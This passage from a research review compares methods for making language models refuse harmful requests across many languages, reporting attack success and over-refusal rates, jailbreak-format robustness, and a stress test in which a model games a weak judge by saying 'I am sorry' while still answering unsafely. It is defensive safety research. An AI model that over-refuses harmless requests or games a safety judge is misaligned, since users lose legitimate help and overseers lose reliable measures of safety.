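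The over-refusal rates may look worse than they are, since the main judge counted hedged or partial answers as refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues checked a sample of responses from Apertus and Llama and counted only complete refusals, most of the over-refusal attributed to SFT disappeared.

### The exceptions in African languages

Hausa and Zulu account for most of the gap between trained and held-out languages in Apertus. After training, the model's attack success rate was 6.9% in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu, but averaged about 1.4% across the other 14 held-out languages. Without Hausa and Zulu, the gap shrinks from 1.2 percentage points to 0.3.

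The training data included three other African languages, which allows a rough comparison. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

| Language | In training? | Apertus ASR (%) | Apertus over-refusal (%) | Llama ASR (%) | Llama over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 15.3 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 4.5 |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9 → 1.4 | 7.1 → 10.5 | 16.8 → 2.6 | 5.8 → 5.6 |
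| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 27.3 | 20.4 → 2.4 | 0.0 → 14.7 |
| Hausa | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 0.0 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 10.4 → 7.7 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 3.3 → 0.0 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Apertus started out less safe in the three trained languages than in Hausa and Zulu, and ended up much safer in them. This is good evidence that direct safety data still matter in some languages. Yoruba is a weaker example than Amharic or Swahili, because Apertus also began refusing more than a quarter of the harmless Yoruba requests. The over-refusal rates of zero are also uncertain, because each model's average includes at least one language with fewer than 30 usable replies.

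Including a language in safety training did not always make the model safer in that language. Olmo was trained on Amharic data, but its attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. It refused almost no harmless Amharic requests before or after training, so there is no sign that it learned to refuse in Amharic. The attack success rate may have started low because Olmo understood Amharic poorly, and training may have made more of its replies intelligible enough to be harmful.

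The size of the increase is uncertain. At least one language in Olmo's average after training has fewer than 30 usable replies. If that language is Amharic, its rate of 23.1% means either 3 unsafe replies out of 13 or 6 out of 26. Leaving Amharic out lowers Olmo's average for trained languages from 2.8% to 2.3%, which doubles the gap with the held-out languages to one percentage point.

All the MSafeTemp models learned from the same mix of languages, so the experiment shows that refusal carries over from 44 languages, but not that all 44 were necessary. Training on English data alone might have achieved much of the same result.

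### English-only and multilingual training in RefusEU

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) compares English-only training with multilingual training. Its dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. A language model wrote the harmful prompts separately in each language instead of translating one English set, so the prompts can differ between languages in more than wording. Each prompt comes with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one.

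The researchers started from 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These "abliterated" models answered most harmful requests, leaving plenty of room for improvement. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on four selections of the data. Each language in a run contributed 2,889 examples. The table gives average attack success rates for the six western European languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and for the six Slavic and Baltic ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

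| Training languages | Examples | 8B, western (%) | 8B, Slavic and Baltic (%) | 70B, western (%) | 70B, Slavic and Baltic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six western | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

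Training on English data alone prevented most of the previously successful attacks in both models. In the 70B model, however, 19.8% of attacks still succeeded in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Adding the other five western languages lowered these rates to 11.1% and 5.8%, and training on all 12 languages, including Slovenian and Slovak, lowered them to 1.5% and 0.7%.

The smaller model does not fit this pattern. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe training on all 12 languages as the safest choice for both models, but their figures support this only for the 70B model. For the 8B model, training on all 12 gave the highest average attack success rate of the four runs, at 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English alone.

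English-only training may have made the 8B model safer partly because the model switched to English, where refusal was easier. After this training, it was much less likely to answer in the language of the prompt, with a drop of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model nearly always kept to the user's language, so it could not benefit in this way.

The English data must have done more than restore safety training that the original Llama models already had. The original 8B model had an attack success rate of 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian, and the English-only version reduced these to 2.1% and 6.2%.

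The run with all 12 languages used 12 times as many examples as the English run, so none of these comparisons separates the effect of adding languages from the effect of adding data. The 70B model might have improved as much with 34,668 English examples.

### Twelve languages with equal amounts of data

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same number of examples, 2,889, in each run. The averages for the other languages are calculated from the paper's figures.

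| Training language | ASR in that language (%) | Average ASR in the other 11 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| French | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| German | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| Italian | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 |

Training on any of the languages protected the others to some extent, compared with the abliterated model, on which attacks succeeded 59% of the time on average. But the choice of training language made an eightfold difference. Training on English worked better than training on the target language itself in 7 of 11 cases. For example, attack success in Portuguese was 0.4% after training on English and 4.9% after training on Portuguese.

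This could be because the model understands English best, so English examples change its handling of meaning more than its handling of particular words. The Latvian examples may also be worse, since language models wrote the prompts and answers and probably write Latvian less well. Switching to English may also explain some of the difference.

These runs compare individual languages with each other, but not one language with a mix of several. A run with 2,889 examples spread over all 12 languages would have shown whether training on more languages helps when the amount of data stays the same.

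Neuwinger and colleagues used MultiJail to test a public version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on RefusEU. Its attack success rate averaged 0.0% across nine languages, compared with 3.3% for the original model and 0.9% for the version trained on MSafeTemp. Only one of the nine languages, Italian, is in RefusEU, so refusal seems to have spread from European languages to others such as Korean, Bengali and Swahili. But every prompt in RefusEU is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse harmless requests too. MultiJail cannot be used to check for this because it contains only harmful prompts.

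### Refusal data that made models less safe

Training on more languages and more examples can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, taken from the multilingual safety benchmark XSafety. They then trained three smaller models to imitate the answers, a form of knowledge distillation. The table gives the share of MultiJail prompts that received an unsafe answer.

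| Model | Before (%) | All answers (%) | Simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The 16.6-point increase in Gemma was consistent over five runs. Qwen's increase was small but also statistically significant, while Llama's was not significant.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject at length. For example, when asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, o1-mini gave a careful historical answer, but Gemma's answer after training went on to list some of his ideas and describe their appeal. A judge model classified 33% of the training answers as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than the original models, even though the dataset was much smaller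 and covered the same languages.

The improvement may not come entirely from removing boundary answers. The same filter also removed the other 10% of answers, which may have included some that complied with harmful requests. Gemma remained less safe than before training, so other causes must have contributed to the decline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitation magnified o1-mini's weaknesses and made the models forget some of their earlier safety training.

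The effects on Swahili and Javanese, which were absent from the training data, differed between models. Llama's unsafe rate fell by about 3 points in both languages. Qwen gave more unsafe replies as its unintelligible or irrelevant ones became less common. Training improved Qwen's writing in these languages but did not make it refuse more often.

### Why Swahili stays near 95% in one model

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), ordinary training also appears to fail completely for Qwen3-8B in Swahili. Qin, Wang and colleagues trained models on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in six other languages. The table gives failure rates on MultiJail, which count both unsafe replies and invalid (unintelligible or irrelevant) ones. The averages for Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai are calculated from the paper's figures.

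| Model | Method | Four languages (%) | Javanese (%) | Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 11.8 | 19.7 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 4.8 | 35.9 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 9.5 | 23.2 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 1.7 | 16.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before training | 16.1 | 39.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 2.9 | 6.3 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 2.9 | 6.7 | 53.3 |
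| Llama-3-8B | Self-distillation | 1.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Qwen's 95% failure rate on the Swahili prompts includes invalid replies as well as harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues found that 87% of its Swahili replies to the same benchmark were invalid before any further training. SFT and DPO did not teach it to write usable Swahili, so its failure rate hardly changed. SFT also badly damaged Llama, whose accuracy on a multilingual exam fell from 48.2% to 17.7%, and some of its apparent safety came from that damage.

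Qin and colleagues propose self-distillation, which trains a model on its own behaviour in English. One copy of the model, the student, receives only a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali. A second copy, the teacher, also receives the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The method needs translated prompts but no example answers, because the teacher provides the target.

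Most tokens in a reply have little to do with refusing. Training therefore gives each token a weight

(1 − H/log 32) × (1 − p)

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the teacher's choice among its 32 most likely tokens, and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's first choice. If the teacher is nearly certain, so that the first factor is 0.9, and the student gives the same token a probability of only 10%, the weight is 0.81. If the student already gives it 95%, the weight is 0.045. Training thus concentrates on places where the model behaves confidently with the English prompt in view and differently without it.

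Llama's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, although training included no Swahili. The English prompt was important. Across all ten languages, Llama's failure rate was 2.0% with the full method and 8.0% when the teacher received the instruction but not the English version. This supports the shared-meaning view, because the model already had the safe behaviour and training made it available in other languages.

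Qwen still failed on about two thirds of the Swahili prompts after self-distillation, but only 6.7% of its replies were now unsafe, while 61% were invalid. The remaining failures were due more to Qwen's weak Swahili than to its refusal training.

### What best predicts success

On present evidence, the number of training languages is a poor predictor of how well refusal carries over to languages left out of training. With self-distillation, training on four languages was enough for near-complete carry-over to Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai. The smaller RefusEU model had a lower average attack success rate after training on English alone than after training on all 12 languages. The 70B model benefited from more languages, but it also received more data. LASA and the multilingual consistency loss improved refusal in unseen languages too, but their experiments did not separate the effect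 of the number of languages from that of the amount of data.

Safety training carries over only slightly better to related languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that relatedness helps because pairs such as Polish and Czech had similar attack success rates in each run. But that similarity could arise because the model handles the two languages similarly. A better test keeps the target languages fixed and changes the training language. In the single-language runs, attack success in the Slavic languages averaged 8.0% after training on another Slavic language and 8.9% after training on a Romance one. In the Romance languages, it averaged 6.6% after training on another Romance language and 7.5% after training on a Slavic one. This advantage of about one percentage point is small compared with the differences between individual training languages.

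Having a close relative among the training languages made even less difference in the MSafeTemp results. Basque, Georgian, Armenian, Irish and Welsh have no such relative, while Bosnian, Belarusian, Catalan, Galician, Icelandic, Luxembourgish, Nepali and Urdu do. After training, average attack success in Apertus was 1.4% for the first group and 1.5% for the second. The corresponding figures were 2.9% and 3.0% in Olmo, and 1.7% for both groups in Llama. With 44 training languages, perhaps every language has enough in common with some of them to benefit.

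Script also matters little. None of the MSafeTemp training languages uses the Georgian or Armenian script, but attack success in Apertus fell to 1.3% in Georgian and 1.1% in Armenian. The two languages with the highest attack success in Apertus, Hausa and Zulu, use the Latin alphabet.

The amount of pretraining text is probably more important, but it is not a complete explanation. Hausa and Zulu have little digital text, but so do Irish, Maltese and Luxembourgish, where attack success in Apertus was 2.1% or lower. The outcome seems to depend on how well a particular model understands and writes the language. The clearest example is Swahili, where the same method and training prompts carried refusal over almost completely in Llama-3-8B, while Qwen3-8B still gave mostly invalid replies.

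The example answers used in training can matter more than any property of the languages. Zhang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both trained Llama-3-8B on XSafety prompts and tested it on MultiJail. SFT brought no improvement in one study, which used answers from o1-mini in ten languages, but cut the average failure rate from 21.2% to 8.5% in the other, which used answers from GPT-4o in four languages. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in scoring and training settings, but Zhang and colleagues' filtering experiment also suggests that the choice of answers matters.

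A fair test of whether adding languages helps would also have to control the number of distinct requests. Suppose a developer has room for 30,000 examples. In English, these could be 30,000 different requests. In 30 languages, they could be 1,000 requests, each translated into all 30 languages, which would cover fewer topics, or 30,000 different requests, with 1,000 in each language. If only the untranslated multilingual set beat English, the developer should write new prompts in each language instead of translating old ones. Translation would be enough if both multilingual sets did.

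## Whether invariance penalties or worst-language weighting improve refusal training

No published study appears to have trained refusal with IRM, group DRO or V-REx using languages as the environments, so the case for all three methods rests on related experiments. One trained refusal with V-REx but used prompt formats as the environments. Another pulled several languages towards English but did not test languages left out of training.

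### Prompt formats as environments

A model may refuse a harmful request stated plainly but comply when it comes inside a role-play or another jailbreak. To study this, *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* took harmful requests from AdvBench and wrote each one in several formats. Some formats, which the researchers call anchors, were multiple-choice or true-or-false questions that a simple program can mark with certainty. The rest were open requests in common jailbreak templates, and a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-14B judged the replies to these during training.

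The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes the ones that score above that prompt's average more likely. They then added either V-REx or their own penalty, anchor invariance regularization (AIR). They repeated the comparison with GSPO, a related algorithm. The table shows group accuracy on safety, the share of requests that the model handled correctly in every format. They used different models and procedures to generate the "new prompts" set.

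| Training | Familiar kinds of prompt (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.15 | 13.73 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.40 | 8.82 |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.62 | 60.78 |
| GSPO | 70.19 | 16.67 |
| GSPO with V-REx | 33.20 | 12.75 |
| GSPO with AIR | 98.08 | 63.73 |

V-REx halved group accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt. Its two figures for these prompts, unlike the other figures, do not match a whole number of requests out of 104, so the researchers may have calculated them differently. On new prompts, the GRPO figures correspond to 14, 9 and 62 of 102 requests. The drop from 14 to 9 could be chance, but the rise to 62 could not. All the safety prompts come from harmful requests, so the scores do not measure over-refusal.

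### Why a symmetric penalty can damage the better context

The paper explains the failure of V-REx through the gradient of its variance term. Let Rₐ be the loss on an anchor format and Rₒ the loss on an open one. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so V-REx minimizes

½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4)(Rₐ − Rₒ)²

The gradient of this objective is

½[1 − λ(Rₒ − Rₐ)] ∇Rₐ + ½[1 + λ(Rₒ − Rₐ)] ∇Rₒ

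where ∇Rₐ and ∇Rₒ are the gradients of the two losses. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a positive weight on ∇Rₐ lowers the anchor's loss and a negative weight raises it. If the model does better on the anchor, the weight turns negative once λ exceeds 1/(Rₒ − Rₐ). Training then makes the model worse at the format it handles well in order to close the gap. With more than two contexts, this happens to any context whose loss is more than 1/(2λ) below the average.

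AIR replaces the variance with a one-way penalty:

½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + λ(Rₒ − sg[Rₐ])²

Here sg is the stop-gradient operator, which treats the current value of Rₐ as a constant during differentiation. The penalty therefore leaves the weight on ∇Rₐ at ½ and changes the weight on ∇Rₒ to ½ + 2λ(Rₒ − Rₐ).

The same arithmetic applies to languages if English is the anchor. Suppose the loss is 0.1 in English and 0.6 in Swahili. The table shows how strongly each objective lowers the two losses. The λ values give V-REx and AIR the same penalty on the squared gap.

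| Objective | Weight on English | Weight on Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group DRO, once all weight has moved | 0 | 1 |
| V-REx, λ = 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| AIR, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Group DRO may give English little weight, but V-REx pushes the English loss up. The harm depends on how much the English and Swahili gradients differ. If they were identical, the terms containing λ would cancel and V-REx would behave like pooled training. The penalty should therefore help or harm less when a model shares more of its refusal mechanism between the two languages.

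The derivation proves that the problem can occur, but not that it caused the poor results. AIR worked best with a λ of about 0.0008 to 0.001. Rewards for the open safety prompts run from −2 to 3.75. If the anchors' rewards lie in the same range, the gap is at most 5.75, and the anchor's weight turns negative only when λ exceeds about 0.17. V-REx could not have reached that threshold with a weight like AIR's. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards before using them. The paper does not give the weight it used for V-REx, and its main results do not separate anchors from open prompts. The mathematics results fit the explanation better. Most formats there are easy to check, so the contexts are more alike, and V-REx lowered group accuracy only from 64.60% to 60.71%.

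V-REx may also have had a badly chosen λ. *RVPO* (2026) penalizes variance between goals for an answer instead of between contexts. It reports that performance rose and fell irregularly as the penalty grew, but it used only one training run per setting.

### What English as an anchor gives up

Raising the loss in the best language can be useful. In the earlier example with languages A, B and C, V-REx could make the model follow the harm feature instead of the wording cue only by raising the loss in A. But the penalty has the same effect whether a low loss comes from a shortcut or from competence, and it is harmful in the second case.

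AIR assumes that the model is already competent in the anchor language. If A is the anchor in that example, both weights remain positive as long as the loss is higher in B than in A. Training therefore produces the best predictor for some mixture of A and B in which B has at least half the weight. That predictor lies between the results of pooled training and group DRO, whose losses in C were 1.66 and 1.38, and never becomes the predictor that uses the harm feature, whose loss in C was 0.64. An anchored penalty is thus closer to worst-language weighting than to invariance, since it can bring Swahili up to the English standard but cannot remove a shortcut that works in English.

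English is also not always the safest language, as Neuwinger and colleagues found for Llama-3.3-70B. When another language has a lower loss than English, AIR's weight on it shrinks and can become negative, so training would make that language less safe to match English. This behaviour was intended for formats with unreliable judges, where an unusually high reward may mean that the model has fooled the judge. A developer working with languages could apply the penalty only when a language does worse than English.

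The concern about unreliable judges does apply to languages, since automated judges are less accurate in some of them. A stress test of AIR replaced the judge for open prompts with a rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". Under GRPO alone, the model earned nearly the maximum reward, but a stronger judge still found its answers unsafe. With AIR, the model also earned the reward, but its answers were much safer. A reliable English judge might similarly limit the damage from a poor Telugu one.

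### Matching each language to English

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, applied an anchored objective to languages directly. MPO stands for multilingual reward gap optimization. For a harmful prompt x with a safe answer t⁺ and a harmful answer t⁻, the reward gap in language l is

Gₗ = log p(t⁺|x)/n⁺ − log p(t⁻|x)/n⁻

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of tokens in the two answers. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap averaged 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. A typical token of the safe answer was thus about 4.9 times as probable as one of the harmful answer in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

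For each translated prompt, MPO minimizes

(βGₗ − G_English)²

G_English comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so training cannot close the gap by making English worse. A second term keeps the model's hidden states on English prompts close to their original values.

Dividing by length is essential. When Zhao and colleagues left it out, the average failure rate on Llama was 45.1%, worse than the 31.9% before training. The gap used in DPO, which compares total probabilities with a reference model's, was slightly larger in Swahili than in English, even though the model was much less safe in Swahili. A penalty on that gap would have made the languages more alike in a quantity that did not track refusal.

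MPO resembles V-REx in penalizing differences between languages. When β is 1, its average penalty over prompts equals

(difference between the average gaps)² + variance of the difference from prompt to prompt

The first part equals, up to a constant, a two-language V-REx penalty computed on reward gaps instead of losses. The second part is stricter because it requires agreement on each prompt. Unlike V-REx, MPO also fixes the English target and has no pooled loss alongside the penalty. For Gemma and Qwen, Zhao and colleagues set β to 1.5, so the target for the other languages was only two thirds of the English gap.

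Safe behaviour does not require equal refusal margins across languages. *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* distinguishes equal margins from equal decisions, because two translations can have different refusal scores and still both be refused. A penalty on unequal margins therefore directs training effort to languages in which the model already refuses reliably.

### What MPO achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained on 100 harmful prompts in English and six other languages, giving 700 preference pairs. The table shows average failure rates on MultiJail in English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. Failures include irrelevant replies as well as unsafe ones. The fourth column gives the best result from the other eight methods they tried.

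| Model | Before training (%) | DPO (%) | Best other method (%) | MPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.91 | 14.65 | 11.48 | 5.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.95 | 10.64 | 8.78 | 6.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.62 | 36.03 | 33.18 | 30.32 |

MPO was the best method on all three models, and general ability hardly changed. But Qwen's failure rate in Swahili was still 92%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model's weak ability in the language.

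One variation calculated the English target from the model in training instead of the frozen copy. This allowed the English gap to move towards the others, making it the closest thing to a test of a symmetric penalty across languages. On Llama, the English failure rate rose from 14.6% to 56.5%, a risk that follows from the derivation. But Gemma and Qwen did not collapse, and their average failure rates were 8.0% and 35.1%. The test is also harsher than V-REx because it has no pooled loss, and the matching term alone does not prevent all the gaps from shrinking towards zero together.

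MPO's benefit may not depend on matching the English gap on each prompt. When Zhao and colleagues gave every prompt the same target of 1.58, the average English gap, Llama's failure rate was 5.1%, slightly lower than with MPO. Its score in multilingual conversation was 5.17 out of 10, compared with 5.25 for MPO. They describe the gains from a fixed target as limited, but on these figures the 1.58 target did about as well as MPO. A target of 2.0 reduced failures to 2.1% but also lowered the conversation score to 4.47. Much of MPO's advantage may therefore come from stopping at a moderate gap, while DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart.

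The choice of anchor mattered more. With Bengali as the target language, Llama's average failure rate rose to 58.2%. Qwen's failure rate was lower with Chinese as the anchor (30.3%) than with English (35.6%).

These experiments tested only languages used in training and did not measure over-refusal. Later comparisons included some unseen languages. Yang and colleagues used MPO as a baseline for two models, training on English, Chinese and Korean. With MPO, attack success was at most 3% in the training languages and 2% in Thai, but 14% and 16% in Bengali and 28% and 46% in Swahili. Bu and colleagues tested five unseen languages and found that MPO, which anchors several languages to English, did no better than English-only DPO.

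Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether MPO helps at all. Neuwinger and colleagues, using a different judge from Zhao and colleagues, retested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with MPO. Its average attack success rate across nine languages was 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the original model. Irrelevant replies cannot explain the whole disagreement between the studies. Such replies should be rare in English, yet the original model's English rate was 1.6% in the retest and 14.6% in Zhao and colleagues' test. The original model also failed so rarely in the retest that MPO had little room to improve it.

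Qin and colleagues report average failure rates of 14.9% and 12.4% with MPO on two models, using different training languages and counting unintelligible replies as failures. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) used yet another judge and found that adding a small direct change to the model's weights after MPO gave the fewest unsafe replies on nearly every model tested. Because of these differences, only comparisons within each study are informative. None of the studies compares MPO with V-REx or group DRO.

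### Earlier work on groups of preferences

A symmetric variance penalty has helped in at least one language-model experiment. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, trained assistants by reinforcement learning without labelling the groups in advance. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. A classifier sorts the model's answers into two groups so that the average rewards of the groups differ as much as possible.
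2. The model trains to maximize its average reward minus a multiple of the variance between the groups.

"Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning" applies an invariance penalty to the assistant itself, not to the reward model that scores its answers. It reports more stable training and better generalization on general assistance and summarization than with PPO, the standard algorithm at the time. Part of the gain may come from also letting the model move further from its starting point on the harder group of data.

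For refusal, inferred groups could reveal weaknesses that grouping by language would miss, such as slang that the model misreads in several languages. But the classifier could equally pick out a group of requests that are just ambiguous, and the penalty would then push towards equal rewards where they should differ.

Researchers have also applied distributionally robust optimization to DPO. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) was an early example, and *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) developed two scalable algorithms with theoretical guarantees. The 2025 paper reports gains when people's preferences at test time differ from those in training. An unseen language poses a different problem, because the preferred action may stay the same while the model's ability to understand the request changes.

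### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would use the same requests, number of updates and starting model for every method. A developer could take 1,000 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts from MSafeTemp and translate them into 20 languages, giving 40,000 examples. The methods would then differ only in what they add to the ordinary training loss.

| Arm | Addition to the ordinary loss |
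|---|---|
| Pooled training | None |
| IRMv1 | Its gradient penalty, applied to the refusal score |
| V-REx | The variance of the refusal loss across languages |
| Group DRO | Adjustable weights, with harmful and harmless requests in separate groups |
| Anchored | A penalty on each language whose refusal loss is above that of English |
| English only | None, with 20 English paraphrases of each request in place of the translations |

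The refusal score would be the average log-probability per token of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer. Both answers are in the same language, so much of the difference in fluency between languages cancels. The refusal loss would penalize low scores on harmful requests and high scores on harmless ones. Group DRO would need the single-group control that earlier work on creoles showed to be necessary.

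The English-only arm has the same number of examples and distinct requests as the others. If it did as well in unseen languages as pooled training, the extra languages would have contributed nothing.

Translated data alone would not be a fair test of IRMv1 and V-REx, because its cues may not vary between languages. The developer should therefore repeat the experiment with a planted cue. For example, blunt wording could predict harm 95% of the time in half of the training languages and 75% in the other half, but only 10% in the held-out ones. If the penalties failed even with the planted cue, they would be unsuitable in this form for refusal training. If they helped with the planted cue but not with the ordinary translations, the methods would work, but the translations would contain no suitable shortcut for them to remove.

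The held-out languages should include close relatives of the training languages and languages from other families, each at several resource levels. Some should be languages in which the starting model is often unsafe, because MPO and other methods have looked equally good in languages where the model was already mostly safe. Results from the held-out languages must not influence λ, the learning rate or the stopping point, since DomainBed showed how much such choices can favour one method. Those settings could instead be chosen by trying 20 combinations per arm, leaving out five training languages at a time, which takes 80 short runs per arm.

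The evaluation needs to measure attack success, over-refusal on the matched harmless requests, and comprehension in every held-out language. The model could summarize each request in English to test comprehension. A separate judge should also mark irrelevant replies, as Zhang and colleagues did in their test of commercial models. Without these checks, a training arm could appear safer because it had damaged the model's ability to understand Swahili.

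More than one judge should score attack success. Neuwinger and colleagues compared three judges and found that agreement with their main judge was high on over-refusal, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only 0.40 to 0.46 on attack success. The judges agreed on the direction of large changes but not always on changes of less than two percentage points, and the arms may well differ by less than that.

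### Why the number of languages limits the conclusion

Thousands of prompts per language can make a comparison look more precise than it is. A model that understands Zulu poorly will fail on many Zulu prompts for the same reason. Those failures are not independent, so each language counts as only one observation about unseen languages in general.

The trained Apertus-8B from Neuwinger and colleagues shows the size of the problem. Its attack success rate averaged 2.3% over 16 held-out languages, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard error of the average is therefore

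2.4 / √16 = 0.6 points

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%. If there were 1,000 prompts in each language and someone treated all 16,000 replies as independent, the standard error would come out at 0.12 points, five times too small. Neuwinger and colleagues calculate their own intervals by resampling families of prompts. This shows how much the results might change with other requests, but not with other languages.

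Suppose that two arms each have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If their results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.85 points. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it were at least about 2.5 points, which is more than the average attack success rate.

Pairing helps because both arms are tested on the same languages. The developer subtracts one arm's rate from the other's in each language and analyses the 16 differences. If the two arms' rates have a correlation of 0.9 across languages, meaning that a language that is hard for one arm is usually hard for the other, the differences have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The standard error of the mean difference then falls to 0.27 points, and the smallest detectable difference to about 0.8 points. Detecting a difference of half a point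 would take about 40 held-out languages, so MSafeTemp's 60 languages would be just enough if 20 were used for training.

Even then, a few languages could determine the result. Without Hausa and Zulu, the standard deviation in Apertus is only 0.4 points, so a method that helped only in those two languages could look like a general improvement. The developer should report the low-resource languages separately and include more of them. Two closely related languages, such as Catalan and Galician, also provide less information than two unrelated ones.

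Pairing does not remove differences between training runs. A lucky run can make one arm look better in all 40 languages, so the developer should train each arm several times with different random seeds and check that the advantage persists.
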